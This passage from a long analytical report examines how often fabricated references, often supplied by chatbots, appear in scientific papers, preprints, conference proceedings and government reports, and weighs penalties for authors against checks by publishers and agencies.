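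This condition probably excludes most fabricated references from the audit, because a work that does not exist has no PubMed identifier. According to a reader who commented on the Retraction Watch report, few journals ask authors to supply these identifiers, so the publisher or PubMed Central usually has to add them later with matching software. If that is right, a fabricated reference normally gets no identifier and is left out of the audit. It is included only if the software matches it to the wrong article or a chatbot has supplied a false identifier. The commenter's example is a 2025 materials science article with at least nine invented references, one of them credited to "J. Doe" and "J. Smith". Their DOIs do not resolve, and the article is not in PubMed Central anyway.

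The excluded references, about 28.5 million without an identifier, are numerous enough to account for the whole difference. If roughly 1.2% of them were fabricated, the rate for PubMed Central as a whole would reach 0.27%. That share is plausible because most invented works would lack an identifier, and checking a random sample of these references by hand would settle the question.

The *Lancet* audit's filters must also have discarded some fabricated references, such as those whose invented titles resemble real ones. The filters had to be strict because, with nearly 100 million references, even a tiny error rate produces a great many false positives, which Topaz told 林 was the hardest technical problem. Zhao and colleagues did not need such strict filters, because subtracting the old level removes false positives in bulk. Their estimate could instead be too high, because anything else that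 has made references harder to match since 2022 counts as fabrication.

### A check by hand

*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) reports a smaller study that helps to decide between the two. *Nature*'s news team worked with Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software to publishers. Grounded AI drew a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from 2025, with equal numbers from five large publishers in each month, and ranked them by how suspicious their references looked. The journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. In 65, they found at least one reference to a publication that did not seem to exist. In 22, the references were genuine, and 13 remained unclear.

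Sixty-five in 4,000 is 1.6% of papers. The true share in the sample is probably higher, because the software found some risk in a few hundred more papers that nobody checked by hand. The *Lancet* audit found that 0.22% of papers from 2025 were affected, about a seventh of the journalists' figure. Some of the difference may be because the journalists' sample covered all subjects, not just medicine. But the journalists searched for each work directly rather than relying on a statistical excess, so their result is good evidence that the *Lancet* count is much too low.

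Zhao and colleagues' rate may still not be exactly right. If papers have about 50 references each, as in PubMed Central, and affected papers have an average of 1.4 fabricated ones, as in the *Lancet* audit, then 1.6% of papers being affected corresponds to about one fabricated reference in 2,200. Since the 1.6% is a minimum, a rate between one in 2,200 and one in 370 would fit both the hand check and the statistical estimate. The calculation is rough, but the *Lancet* figure for 2025, one in 12,500, is far below this range.

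Naddaf and Quill extrapolate their result to the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025 and estimate that more than 110,000 contain an invalid reference. This assumes that other publishers resemble the five large ones. Kathryn Weber-Boer of Digital Science, a research-data company, told them that the real number is almost certainly higher because small publishers have fewer resources for checking. Grounded AI, which chose the sample and the ranking, benefits from a high number, but the journalists' own check limits how much that interest could have inflated the figure of 65.

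### Counts at computing conferences

Computer scientists have studied their own conferences most closely. They often report the share of papers with a fabricated reference instead of the share of references that are fabricated, and the first figure is much larger. If one reference in 1,000 is fabricated and a typical paper has 40 references, up to 4% of papers may contain a fabricated one.

Sakai and colleagues screened all 17,842 papers from three conferences on language processing (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. Their software flagged references that mentioned these conferences or arXiv and whose titles it could not find in the databases. The researchers then checked the 2,950 papers with flagged references by hand and found fabricated references in 295 of them. If a similar work existed, they counted a reference as fabricated only when at least two details, such as the title and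 the authors, disagreed with every reliable record. They ignored most references to journals and other conferences, so 295 is a minimum.

| Conferences | Papers examined | Papers affected | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024 | 7,236 | 0.28% | Sakai and colleagues |
| The same, 2025 | 10,606 | 2.59% | Sakai and colleagues |
| Eight AI and security conferences, 2020–2025 | 56,381 | 1.07% | Xu and colleagues |
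| NeurIPS, 2025 | 4,841 | 1.1% | GPTZero, a seller of checking software |
| NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | Accepted papers | About 5%, with at least two each | Russinovich and colleagues |

Two of these counts disagree about the same event, NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and false references, scanned most of the accepted papers, and its staff verified what the software flagged. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that this scan found 100 fabricated references in 53 papers. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) used their own free software to check papers from NeurIPS and three other conferences. They found that about one paper in twenty at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security had two or more likely fabrications. Including papers with only one would raise that share.

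Their definition explains at least part of this, because it includes real works cited with a substantially wrong author list. Language models often get co-authors wrong, so these could be a large share of the total. The definition excludes differences in year or venue and small variations in names. The rates per reference from Russinovich and colleagues are mostly below 1%, which is compatible with the 0.39% for arXiv.

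GPTZero has a commercial reason to find many false references. Fortune (2026) reports that ICLR, another machine-learning conference, has hired the company to check its submissions. Yet GPTZero's count is much lower than the other one, perhaps because it published the references and the papers' titles, and so had to be able to defend every case.

Smaller fields of computing have the same problem. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) covers four conferences on high-performance computing. The researchers found no untraceable references in the 2021 proceedings, but in 2025 they found them at all four conferences, in under 2% to nearly 6% of papers. They found 38 such references in 13 of 353 papers. In computing education, Denny and colleagues checked 464 suspicious references and could prove only 30 to be fabricated, all in recent papers. At SIGCSE TS, the field's largest conference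 in their study, the number of proven fabrications rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. A few careless authors can greatly shift percentages from such small sets. One paper at a British conference contained seven of the 30 fabricated references.

An estimate can also be wrong by orders of magnitude if software misreads the papers. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* (2026) revisits an earlier claim that 17.0% of references in AI survey papers did not exist. That figure came from text extracted from PDF files, where line breaks and columns can garble a title. When the references were taken from the source files instead, the rate fell to 0.14%. The earlier method also missed fabrications, because it extracted no references from three of the four papers that contained them. A raw count of unmatched references has no safeguard against such errors. Subtracting a baseline, as Zhao and colleagues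 did, protects against constant errors, and the manual checks at the language-processing conferences protect against most false positives.

### Which papers and authors

In the *Lancet* audit, 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers (91%) had one or two fabricated references, and 246 (9%) had three or more. Those 246 papers must contain between 18% and 37% of all the fabricated references found in the audit, which is a disproportionate share but still a minority. The most extreme case CIDRAP mentions is a 2025 surgical article in which 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated.

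Zhao and colleagues found a similar spread. In PubMed Central, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 1.43 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.018 points. They conclude that a "few bad apples" cannot explain the rise. Their data give weaker support for this conclusion on SSRN, where the share of papers with at least half of their references unmatched rose by 2 points. Authors probably ask a chatbot for a few extra sources and accept them unchecked. Several Dutch scientists whose work contained fabricated references gave *De Groene Amsterdammer* a similar account, according to Cursor. They said they had asked a chatbot an innocent question, such as whether they had overlooked an important source.

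Fabricated references appear in nearly every field, but Zhao and colleagues estimate much higher rates in the social sciences and computer science, where AI-assisted writing is especially common. Within each collection, papers by one author or a small team have higher rates than those by large teams. Large teams have more people who might notice an unfamiliar title, although small teams may differ in other ways too.

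Authors with little experience are over-represented among those who cite fabricated works. The same team compared papers containing unmatched references with others from the same field and period, and counted the last author's publications up to 2022, since the last author is often the most senior. After allowing for ordinary matching errors, the team found that last authors who cited fabricated works had 62.1% fewer earlier papers on arXiv, 62.6% fewer on bioRxiv and 73.2% fewer on SSRN, but only 27.4% fewer in PubMed Central.

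By 2025 these authors had caught up with the comparison group in output. The researchers think this is because language models help inexperienced or sloppy authors produce many papers quickly. Some catching up would have happened anyway, because many authors with few papers before 2023 were just starting their careers. Experienced authors also publish fabricated references. Cursor reports that an emeritus professor near the top of the Dutch list had more than twenty in five recent articles.

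When Zhao and colleagues divided the biomedical journals into ten groups by impact, fabricated references were clearly least common in the highest group and most common in the lowest. Rates in the other eight groups ranged from 0.11% to 0.24%, with no consistent trend. Topaz told Retraction Watch that the cases in the *Lancet* audit were concentrated in large open-access journals. Because the audit covered only open-access articles, it cannot show whether subscription journals do better. Peer review evidently stops few of these references, since all the journal and conference papers discussed here had passed it.

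Review articles deserve separate attention because doctors and guideline writers rely on them. CIDRAP gives their fabrication rate as 16.7 per 10,000 papers, 57% higher than the 10.6 for other types. These rates probably count affected papers, not fabricated references. The whole audit found 4,046 fabricated references, or 16.4 per 10,000 papers, and if the two rates counted references, the overall figure would be closer to 10.6 because most papers are not reviews. The distinction matters because reviews have longer reference lists, as Topaz told 林. If a typical review cites about 50% more works than another article, its higher rate may reflect only the length of its list, though a reader is still more likely to find a fabricated reference in a review.

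Zhao and colleagues found that many of the names in fabricated references belong to nobody with a publication record. Others match real researchers, who are then credited with work that doesn't exist. These researchers have on average 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than the people named in comparable real references, and they are somewhat more often men. Some of the invented works now have Google Scholar entries because other papers cite them, so an author who searches for a fabricated title may find what looks like a record of it. The number of such entries has grown steeply since 2024.

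## Scientific publishing: penalties for authors or checks by publishers

Peer review lets most fabricated references through, and researchers disagree about who should stop them. Some argue that authors are responsible for every reference in a paper and deserve punishment for false ones. The preprint server arXiv and several computing conferences have adopted this position. Others want publishers to check every reference list before publication and to rescreen published papers. Several large publishers now check submissions, but there is little sign that they are rescreening old papers.

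### arXiv's one-year ban

Authors may use language models to write papers for arXiv, but its code of conduct makes everyone who signs a paper fully responsible for its contents, whatever tool produced them. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a standard penalty for authors who submit a model's output unchecked. He wrote in a post, quoted by Research Information, that "we can't trust anything in the paper" when this happens. In an interview with Nature, he asked what else authors are "not checking for" if they skip such a simple check.

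The penalty requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check the output. Such evidence includes a hallucinated reference, a chatbot's remark left in the text or, in an example that 404 Media reproduces, a note to fill in the real numbers from the experiments. arXiv's moderators look for this evidence with the help of a detection algorithm, and readers can file a complaint about a paper that is already online. According to The Next Web, a section chair must confirm the evidence before arXiv imposes the penalty.

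A first offence brings a one-year ban. After that year, the author may post only papers that a "reputable peer-reviewed venue" has already accepted. Authors can appeal to the moderators.

arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, later described a milder version. He told CERN Courier (2026) that a suspended author can ask for reinstatement and that arXiv demands peer-reviewed work only in some cases, depending on the offence. It usually drops the demand after three such papers. Dietterich had mentioned no end to it. The difference matters a great deal in fields where researchers read preprints long before the journal version, because an author who must always wait for peer review would be permanently months behind. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, notes that Dietterich announced the rule in a thread on X and not on a formal arXiv page, which may explain why the two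 accounts differ.

A nonexistent reference is weaker evidence of AI use than the word "incontrovertible" suggests, but the other explanations hardly excuse the author. Someone who made up a reference by hand has done something worse, and someone who copied a faulty entry evidently didn't read the work. The more serious risk is that a moderator fails to find a real work in an obscure journal. The section chair's confirmation and the appeal guard against that.

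### Rejections at conferences

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) punished authors whose papers it had already accepted for its 2026 meeting. The ACL ethics policy requires authors to agree to be accountable for all aspects of their work. Reviewers noticed nonexistent references in some submissions, which the organisers desk-rejected (turned down without completing the review), but missed others. Before publication, the organisers ran an automated check on the final versions, and senior members of the programme committee confirmed each flagged reference by hand. ACL reports that over 100 accepted papers cited works that do not exist, and the organisers rejected all of these papers.

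They treated a nonexistent reference as a breach of ethics whether a person or a model wrote it, so they did not have to prove that a machine was responsible. They expressed regret and acknowledged that some authors might already have made travel plans. ACL later decided that the affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process. The authors lost a publication and some months of work, but ACL did not ban them.

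For its 2026 conference, EMNLP went further and used GPTZero's software to check every entry in every submission's bibliography. Senior committee members verified what the software flagged. Sakai and colleagues had found hallucinated citations in more than 100 of the papers EMNLP accepted in 2025. The 2026 *Call for Main Conference Papers* warned that the organisers might reject submissions with such citations and bar all their authors. According to GPTZero, those authors could be excluded from both the 2026 and 2027 conferences.

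The organisers announced the outcome on 28 August. They rejected 258 submissions by 1,166 authors, according to a summary of their statement in *258篇论文因参考文献问题被拒* (2026), a post by Paperpal, which sells its own reference checker. They imposed much less than the maximum penalty. The authors could not enter the rejected papers for EMNLP 2026, but only the 35 who had several papers rejected face recommended restrictions in 2027. The organisers also referred the cases to ACL's ethics committee.

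Other venues have adopted variants, including EACL, the European counterpart of ACL, which has published its rule for 2027. Naddaf and Quill report that at ICLR, GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000 for manual checks. About 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged citations. The chairs rejected those with confirmed fabrications but declined to say how many. Naddaf and Quill also interviewed Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy* and rejected a quarter of some 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references.

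| Venue | What it checks | Grounds for penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Papers that moderators, software or readers find suspect | Incontrovertible evidence of unchecked AI output | One-year ban, then peer review first, at least in some cases |
| ACL 2026 | Final versions of accepted papers | A citation to a nonexistent work | Rejection; authors may resubmit |
| EMNLP 2026 | Every submission | One nonexistent title, or three references with at least half the authors wrong | Rejection; possible limits in 2027 for 35 repeat offenders |
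| EACL 2027 | Every submission | Any unverifiable reference | Possible rejection, and possible exclusion of all authors in 2027 and 2028 |
| ICLR 2026 | Submissions | A confirmed hallucinated reference | Rejection |
| *Review of International Political Economy* | Submissions with unusual reference matches | A fake reference | Rejection, with no resubmission of the work |

EMNLP's standard is the most carefully worded of these, since it allows one or two badly garbled author lists but no invented titles. EACL's term "unverifiable" is looser because, taken literally, it would cover a real work that the committee could not find. The senior members who examine each flag can still accept such a reference.

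Machine learning researchers have not agreed on a standard response to fabricated references. After GPTZero found them in 53 papers from NeurIPS 2025, researchers argued over what to do with papers already accepted. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (Jessica, 2026) gives the options as retracting the papers or letting the authors correct them. In 2026 the NeurIPS position paper track punished authors for a different offence. The organisers decided to reject 178 submissions (18.4%) for breaking the track's rule on AI use, and asked for evidence of substantial human work on 123 more (NeurIPS, 2026). They relied on a model that detects AI-written text. There is good reason to base a penalty on references instead, because anyone can search for a title, but an author can hardly check a detector's judgement.

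### Objections to punishing authors

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can enforce its ban. He points out in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that staff must judge every case and answer every appeal, which would be onerous even if they pursued only a small fraction of offenders. He adds that if they pursue only a few, the other offenders have little reason to start checking.

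Zhao and colleagues found that by August 2025 the share of arXiv papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched had risen by 3.6 percentage points. Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's recent restrictions, reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026. If 3.6% of these contained fabricated references, arXiv, whose moderators are mostly volunteers, would have about 1,450 cases a month to judge, on top of the almost 9,000 support tickets that the month's submissions generated.

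The task would be easier if a few people were responsible for most fabricated references. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, told Nature that he has informal evidence that a few people produce most AI "slop" in general. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin similarly sees the ban as aimed mainly at paper mills, and she welcomes it because research has many rules and few means of enforcing them. But fabricated references are probably less concentrated than slop. Zhao and colleagues found them spread thinly across many papers, and at EMNLP only 3% of authors with a rejected submission had more than one rejected.

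arXiv's overall volume doesn't seem to come from a few people either. On 1 October 2026 arXiv began to limit each submitter to two papers a month, counting rejected ones. Even so, it received 42,000 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). If a handful of prolific submitters had caused the flood, the limit should have reduced it, though co-authors can get round the limit by taking turns to submit.

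A banned author can also publish elsewhere. Natalie Khalil, whose company sells AI tools for peer review, told Nature that the ban therefore treats a symptom. Dietterich replied that this is no reason for arXiv to host irresponsible work and that platforms should cooperate. His reply is a sound defence of arXiv's own collection, but Khalil has a point about science as a whole, because an author who moves to a server with weaker checks adds the same false references to the literature.

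Penalties are harder to justify for innocent co-authors. The 258 submissions that EMNLP rejected had on average at least 4.5 authors each, and in many cases probably only one of them pasted in the fabricated reference. In *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* (Grove, 2026), Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, argues that errors enter a draft as co-authors pass it back and forth. He thinks it is disproportionate to expect each of them to check every citation or face a ban, and compares a hallucinated reference to driving three miles an hour over the speed limit.

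Sigurðsson answers part of this objection. arXiv holds co-authors jointly responsible only if they consented to the paper, and it treats adding someone without their knowledge as serious misconduct, which it would generally refer to the institutions concerned. The defence for penalising those who did consent is that each agreed to answer for the whole paper. That is fair if they can all easily check the references, as they can when the test is whether a title exists. They can also assign the job to one person. However, it does not follow that they all deserve the same penalty as the person who inserted the reference. Rejection affects the authors only through the paper they share, whereas a two-year exclusion also stops each of them from publishing unrelated work with other people.

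arXiv already makes that distinction for very large teams. If a member of a collaboration of thousands posts an offending paper without clearance, arXiv lets the collaboration identify the person and impose the main sanction, although it may suspend that person too. A team of five gets no such arrangement. It would be more consistent to let any team show who was at fault, but arXiv would then have to investigate disputes between co-authors, and it is short of staff as it is.

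Enforcement may also be uneven. According to Zhao, Wang and colleagues in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, an arXiv moderator may notice something odd in a paper's title or abstract, or software may flag features such as an unusual bibliography or "authorship characteristics". Little-known authors may therefore attract more scrutiny than established ones with the same false reference. They do offend more often: 32.1% of the last authors who cited fabricated works on arXiv had no earlier papers there. They will probably also find it hardest to meet the requirement to pass peer review first. EMNLP avoided uneven scrutiny by running the same software on every bibliography.

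Critics and supporters of the penalties also disagree about how bad the offence is. Miller thinks hallucinated references are so obviously wrong that they do little damage, and that citing a real work for something it doesn't say is much worse. He predicts that hallucinated references will disappear within a few years or even months as models improve. David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University, replies that authors who can't be bothered to check references cannot be trusted to scrutinise their data. Stephen Vainker, a teacher and independent researcher who has reported suspected fabrications in education journals, calls a one-year ban "lenient, if anything".

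Miller is right about unsupported citations but wrong that fabricated references are obvious. Reviewers and editors have let thousands through, and other authors have copied some into their own reference lists. Sanders and Vainker have better grounds for saying that the author did not read the cited work. Evidence is needed to determine whether the rest of the paper is also unreliable, and the answer probably differs between a paper with one invented reference in sixty and a paper with eighteen in thirty.

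### Checks before publication

One argument for checks by publishers is efficiency. If a publisher checks a reference list once, later readers don't each have to find the false references themselves. Jessica Waite, a hospital librarian in England, discovered false references in a paper in *Digestive Diseases and Sciences*, a Springer Nature journal, after a colleague asked her to find two of the articles it cited. Retraction Watch reports that 12 of the paper's 14 references did not exist. Waite could see how one or two might slip through, but she called 12 "a preposterous number".

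Topaz and his colleagues, who carried out the *Lancet* audit, also want publishers to act, and recommend automated checks before peer review and retrospective screening of published papers. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that they also want indexing services to attach integrity flags to article records and research-integrity databases to add a category for fabricated references. Published papers would still need rescreening if AI improved because, as Topaz told Retraction Watch, the false references already in print will not go away.

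Publishers have moved at different speeds:

- Frontiers screens manuscripts at submission with its own AI tool and finds possible reference problems in around 5% of them.
- IOP Publishing uses Grounded AI's software on submissions to all the journals it owns.
- Springer Nature announced a tool in April 2025 that looks for irrelevant references, and described hallucinated ones as an area it was "actively exploring".
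- Wiley's publishing platform automatically screens submissions for referencing errors and alerts editors to concerns.
- PLOS was still "exploring options" for screening references across its journals in May 2026.

The Frontiers figure of 5% is better read as the share of manuscripts that need a second look than as a rate of fabrication. The tool also flags references to retracted or irrelevant work, and Elena Vicario, who heads research integrity at Frontiers, told Naddaf and Quill that some flagged references turn out to be fine.

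Publishers also differ in how they respond to false references. Springer Nature withdraws the submission. Sage and Taylor & Francis may reject it, or ask for a revision if the errors leave the conclusions intact and don't suggest wider misconduct. Wiley may ask authors to clarify minor issues. A single invented reference might therefore lead one publisher to withdraw a paper and another only to query the author.

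Journal policies place most of the responsibility on authors. Most publishers require authors to disclose AI use, though they disagree about which uses must be disclosed. Policies also require a human to oversee the tool. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose guidance many journals follow, advises editors on how to handle a problem after someone has reported it. Under its retraction guidelines, editors should consider retracting a paper when there is clear evidence that the findings are unreliable, and correcting it when a small part of an otherwise reliable paper is wrong. An editor could follow both the journal policies and the COPE guidelines without checking any references before publication.

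The largest publishers, Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley, each told Naddaf and Quill that they check references during screening and editing. Yet in the hand check of 2025 publications, the journalists found more than five from each publisher with references they could not validate. Copy-editors have long checked references for style and completeness, but an invented reference can easily pass such a check.

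Some evidence suggests that the newer checks help. Joe Shockman, who runs Grounded AI, told Naddaf and Quill that its software flags about ten times as many problematic citations in submissions as in published papers, which would mean that publishers catch most of them. Shockman's company sells the software, but the difference is too large to dismiss. It could also have another cause. Careless manuscripts often have other faults, so editors would reject many of them without noticing the references.

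### Correcting or retracting published papers

Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, argue that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. They hope that retractions will make other authors check more carefully. Sanders agrees, arguing that the error destroys readers' trust even if the main conclusions stand.

David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, would judge a fabricated reference by its role in supporting the results. He and Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University argue that in a review or a bibliometric study, where the cited works are the data, a nonexistent work can amount to fabricated data and count as misconduct. Topaz takes a similar position and would correct papers with one or two incidental fabrications, many of which he thinks are honest mistakes. PLOS doesn't automatically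 classify a fabricated reference as misconduct, because misconduct involves intent, and the author's institution has to judge intent.

Resnik's test is better for deciding whether readers can still rely on a paper, and it fits COPE's guidelines. It takes more work to apply, because an editor has to read the passage and decide how much depends on the reference. Automatic retraction requires only checking whether the reference exists, but it would also remove sound work because a sentence in the introduction cites a nonexistent reference.

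Correction also has a weakness, as the paper that Waite reported shows. Its author told Retraction Watch that she had submitted the wrong draft by mistake, and supplied a new list of 21 references, of which the reporters could verify only four. She then sent a third list of 25, all apparently real, and said that the article's claims remained unchanged. As with the corrected US children's health assessment, it is hard to be confident that the sources shaped the claims if the claims stayed the same through two complete changes of sources. An editor who accepts a corrected list should at least ask whether the new works support the text, which requires a claim check.

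Some corrections are straightforward. In January 2026 the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac reported a garbled reference to his own work in the *International Dental Journal*, and by March the journal had corrected it to cite his real preprint. A co-author of the paper said the faulty reference came from a chatbot's suggestion and did not affect the conclusions. Chris Graf of Springer Nature says authors have sometimes documented how a false reference arose, for example through a translation tool, and shown that the rest of the paper is reliable. He says such references more often reflect broader problems. The British Educational Research Association removed 19 papers in May 2026, and Vainker has urged it to retract more papers with suspected AI-generated references.

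Tougher punishment for retractions could make it harder to clean up old papers, because journals and universities may become less willing to correct them. India's main research funding agency will soon require applicants to declare retractions, and the national university ranking will mark down institutions that have many. Sholto David, who investigates research misconduct, warns in Grove's article that such measures may discourage universities from retracting their own bad research.

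### What present review misses

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of fabricated references submitted to arXiv pass moderation. They compared accepted papers with 30,981 submissions that arXiv rejected between January 2022 and August 2025. By the end of that period, 2.2% of the references in rejected papers were fabricated, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers.

This is a poor result for arXiv's screening, but not a surprising one, because moderators do not systematically check reference lists and may not open a submission at all. They stopped 21.2% mostly because papers with false references tend to look bad in other ways. The estimate has some technical uncertainty because the team used different software to extract references from rejected papers, although the extraction methods agreed closely in a test on 2,201 papers. It shows how much arXiv's ban would miss if the same screening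 were used to find offenders, but it predates the announcement of the ban by nine months and so cannot be used to judge whether the ban works.

The same team also checked whether fabricated references in bioRxiv preprints remained when the papers were published. Of 9,245 preprints with at least one unmatched reference, 3,992 had appeared in a journal or conference proceedings by December 2025, and the team could compare 2,241 of these with the published version. An estimated 85.3% of the fabricated references remained, although authors, reviewers, editors and copy-editors had all had a chance to remove them.

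That figure covers only papers that journals accepted. It leaves out any manuscript that an editor rejected because of its references and that no other journal took. More than half of the 9,245 preprints had not been published by the cut-off, some because they were too recent and others perhaps because journals had rejected them. Journals may therefore stop more fabricated references than 85.3% suggests, which is consistent with Shockman's comparison of submissions with published papers. Journals seem fairly good at rejecting bad manuscripts but very bad at removing fabricated references from the ones they accept.

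Publishers rarely act on fabricated references after publication. When Topaz and his colleagues finished their audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers. They had acted on only about 45, and some of those actions may have been unrelated to the references. Many of the papers were only months old, and in most cases probably nobody had told the publisher. The figure is therefore strong evidence that waiting for complaints does not work, though only weak evidence that publishers ignore them. Readers rarely do what Waite did, so most of these references will remain in the published papers unless publishers rescreen them.

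### Whether penalties deter

Dietterich said that arXiv publicised its sanctions to deter authors, and Bauchner and Rivara expect retractions to have the same effect. Nobody appears to have measured whether either deters authors. The two large audits end in August 2025 and February 2026, before arXiv announced its ban, so they cannot show its effect. Neither Dietterich nor Sigurðsson said how many suspensions there had been when explaining the rule, so authors have little basis for judging how likely they are to be caught.

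EMNLP 2026 is the closest thing to a test of whether penalties deter authors, and the result is not encouraging. The call for papers warned authors that a hallucinated citation could get their paper rejected and bar them from the conference, but 258 submissions still broke the rule. Some authors may have heeded the warning, so the number could have been higher without it. The 258 submissions can't be compared with the 100 or more affected papers from 2025, because that count covered only accepted papers, while the organisers in 2026 checked every submission.

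A one-year ban from arXiv probably has some effect, because it is a serious loss for a computer scientist and checking whether a title exists takes only a minute or so. Even a modest chance of detection should make checking worthwhile. But a penalty can only influence authors who know about it and realise that their references may be false. Many of those who paste in a few extra sources from a chatbot probably believe that the works are real. A warning on the submission page might reach them better than a harsher penalty, particularly if the system showed them the unmatched references before they submitted.

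arXiv could find out at little cost. Zhao and colleagues already have a method for estimating fabricated references month by month, and Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv, is one of the team. If the rate on arXiv fell after May 2026 while the rate on bioRxiv or SSRN kept rising, the ban would be the likely reason. Software checks introduced at the same time would muddy the comparison, since fewer false references would then appear online even if authors were submitting as many as before. The team would need to count them in everything that authors submit, including the papers that arXiv rejects.

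## Government agencies: checks before release, contract terms and court review

arXiv and the computing conferences can punish authors because their names are on the papers. Most government reports name no author, and outsiders rarely learn who inserted a false reference. Penalties for authors therefore can't do much in government, which is one reason to make the body that issues a document responsible for verifying it.

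The issuing body is also better placed to check references than anyone else. It has the draft before anybody has acted on it, and because it directs the staff or pays the contractor, it can demand a copy of every cited work and refuse to publish until it has them all. The NOTUS reporters had to write to strangers and wait for replies. The public also relies on the issuing body's name. Few readers of an ENISA threat survey know the analysts who wrote it, and they trust the footnotes because ENISA published them.

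A check before release would probably have caught most of the false references in the US children's health assessment. GPTZero ran its bibliography scanner on the assessment on 29 May 2025, at a media outlet's request, and reports that the scanner flagged most of the known fabricated sources. The health department could have run a similar scan a week earlier. GPTZero sells the scanner and has an interest in reporting success, but the result is believable because reporters had found the same faults with ordinary searches.

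### Rachel George's proposal

Rachel George, who teaches international relations at Stanford University, set out a plan for checking citations before publication in Tech Policy Press in July 2026. George criticizes governments for reacting to errors after publication and relying heavily on voluntary disclosure and goodwill. The plan calls on them to treat citation checks as routine infrastructure.

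The plan starts with automated checks. Every reference in an AI-assisted government report should lead to a credible source, and software can do much of the tracing. Publishers already share a screening system, the STM Integrity Hub, and volunteers in the Black Spatula Project use AI to look for mistakes in published papers. A government that commissions research could require a similar audit before publication, much as it requires financial audits before publishing a budget.

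George also wants drafters to use research tools that link to the sources they retrieve and flag any claim for which they find no source. A report should disclose enough about its use of AI for readers to judge how far to trust it, but it doesn't need to include every prompt. Governments should employ trained reviewers for documents with serious consequences, because software makes mistakes and a false accusation can damage someone's reputation.

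The checks and the reviewers are the most valuable parts of this plan. Software can check whether 500 cited works exist much faster than a person can, but a reviewer still has to read the important ones to see whether they support the text. The plan's main weakness is that it covers only "AI-assisted" reports. ENISA did not disclose its use of AI, and the organisation behind Australia's age-assurance trial first denied using any, so a rule limited to declared AI use would have missed both. Agencies should check every report, which would also catch references that people made up or copied from someone else's faulty list.

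George's best argument for checking before release is that officials may act on a security threat assessment at once, and nobody can then undo the decision. By contrast, an appeals court can overturn a ruling that relies on a nonexistent case, as has happened in the United States. George knows of no public example of a fabricated citation corrupting a nuclear assessment, so the most extreme scenario is a warning about what could happen.

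### Duties that already exist

American agencies must already have a process for reviewing information before they release it, under guidelines that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in 2002. Congress required those guidelines in the Information Quality Act, a short provision added to a spending law in December 2000. What an agency publishes must be accurate, reliable and unbiased in substance, and the agency should identify its sources so that readers can judge them. A reference to a nonexistent paper fails that standard. A 2004 OMB bulletin adds peer review for influential scientific information, but journal reviewers' record with references gives little reason to rely on peer review to catch fabricated ones.

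The Act also allows affected people to request a correction and to appeal if the agency refuses. Since 2019, OMB has told agencies to answer within 120 days. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published two notices about teen pregnancy grants on 23 June 2026, with applications due by 23 July. An applicant who spotted a false reference and requested a correction on the first day might have waited until 21 October for an answer, 90 days after the deadline. Courts offer little help if the agency refuses. In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), a federal appeals court held that the Act gives nobody a legal right to accurate information.

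President Trump gave agencies further duties in an executive order on 23 May 2025, six days before NOTUS exposed the children's health assessment. The order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (Federal Register, 2025), begins with the public's falling confidence in scientists. It defines gold standard science by nine criteria, including that the work be reproducible, communicate error and uncertainty, and undergo unbiased peer review, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell's *President Signs EO to Restore Gold Standard for Science*. The Department of Justice's *New Executive Order on “Gold Standard Science”* adds that agencies must publish certain scientific information without waiting for a request.

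None of the nine criteria in the White House's *Restoring Gold Standard Science* mentions references. But the order's definition of weighing evidence requires officials to consider the quality and relevance of each piece of information. They cannot do this for a study without finding it, so an official who followed the definition would discover a fabricated reference.

Agencies enforce the executive order internally. According to Carlton Fields' *Restoring Gold Standard Science Executive Order*, a senior appointee of the agency head runs the process for evaluating violations, and the agency head can ask OMB's director to waive requirements. Like other executive orders, the order gives outsiders no right to sue.

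HHS's grant notices show that these duties achieve little without a specific check. When it published them, HHS was bound by law and by the president's order, issued thirteen months earlier, and had recently been publicly embarrassed over the children's health assessment. Yet most of the articles cited in the notices could not be found as cited, and nobody seems to have searched for the seven titles before publication.

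Other jurisdictions have rules that are even more general:

- **Australia.** The federal policy on responsible use of AI, in force since September 2024, requires agencies to name accountable officials and publish a statement about how they use AI.
- **Canada.** The Treasury Board's guide to generative AI tells federal institutions to take responsibility for what the tools produce and to make sure it is factual. The guide does not bind provinces, so it did not apply to either report in Newfoundland and Labrador.
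- **South Africa.** Section 195 of the constitution requires public administration to give the public "timely, accessible and accurate information".
- **European Union.** Article 50 of the AI Act, which was due to take effect on this point in August 2026, requires disclosure when a body uses AI to generate or manipulate text that informs the public on matters of public interest.

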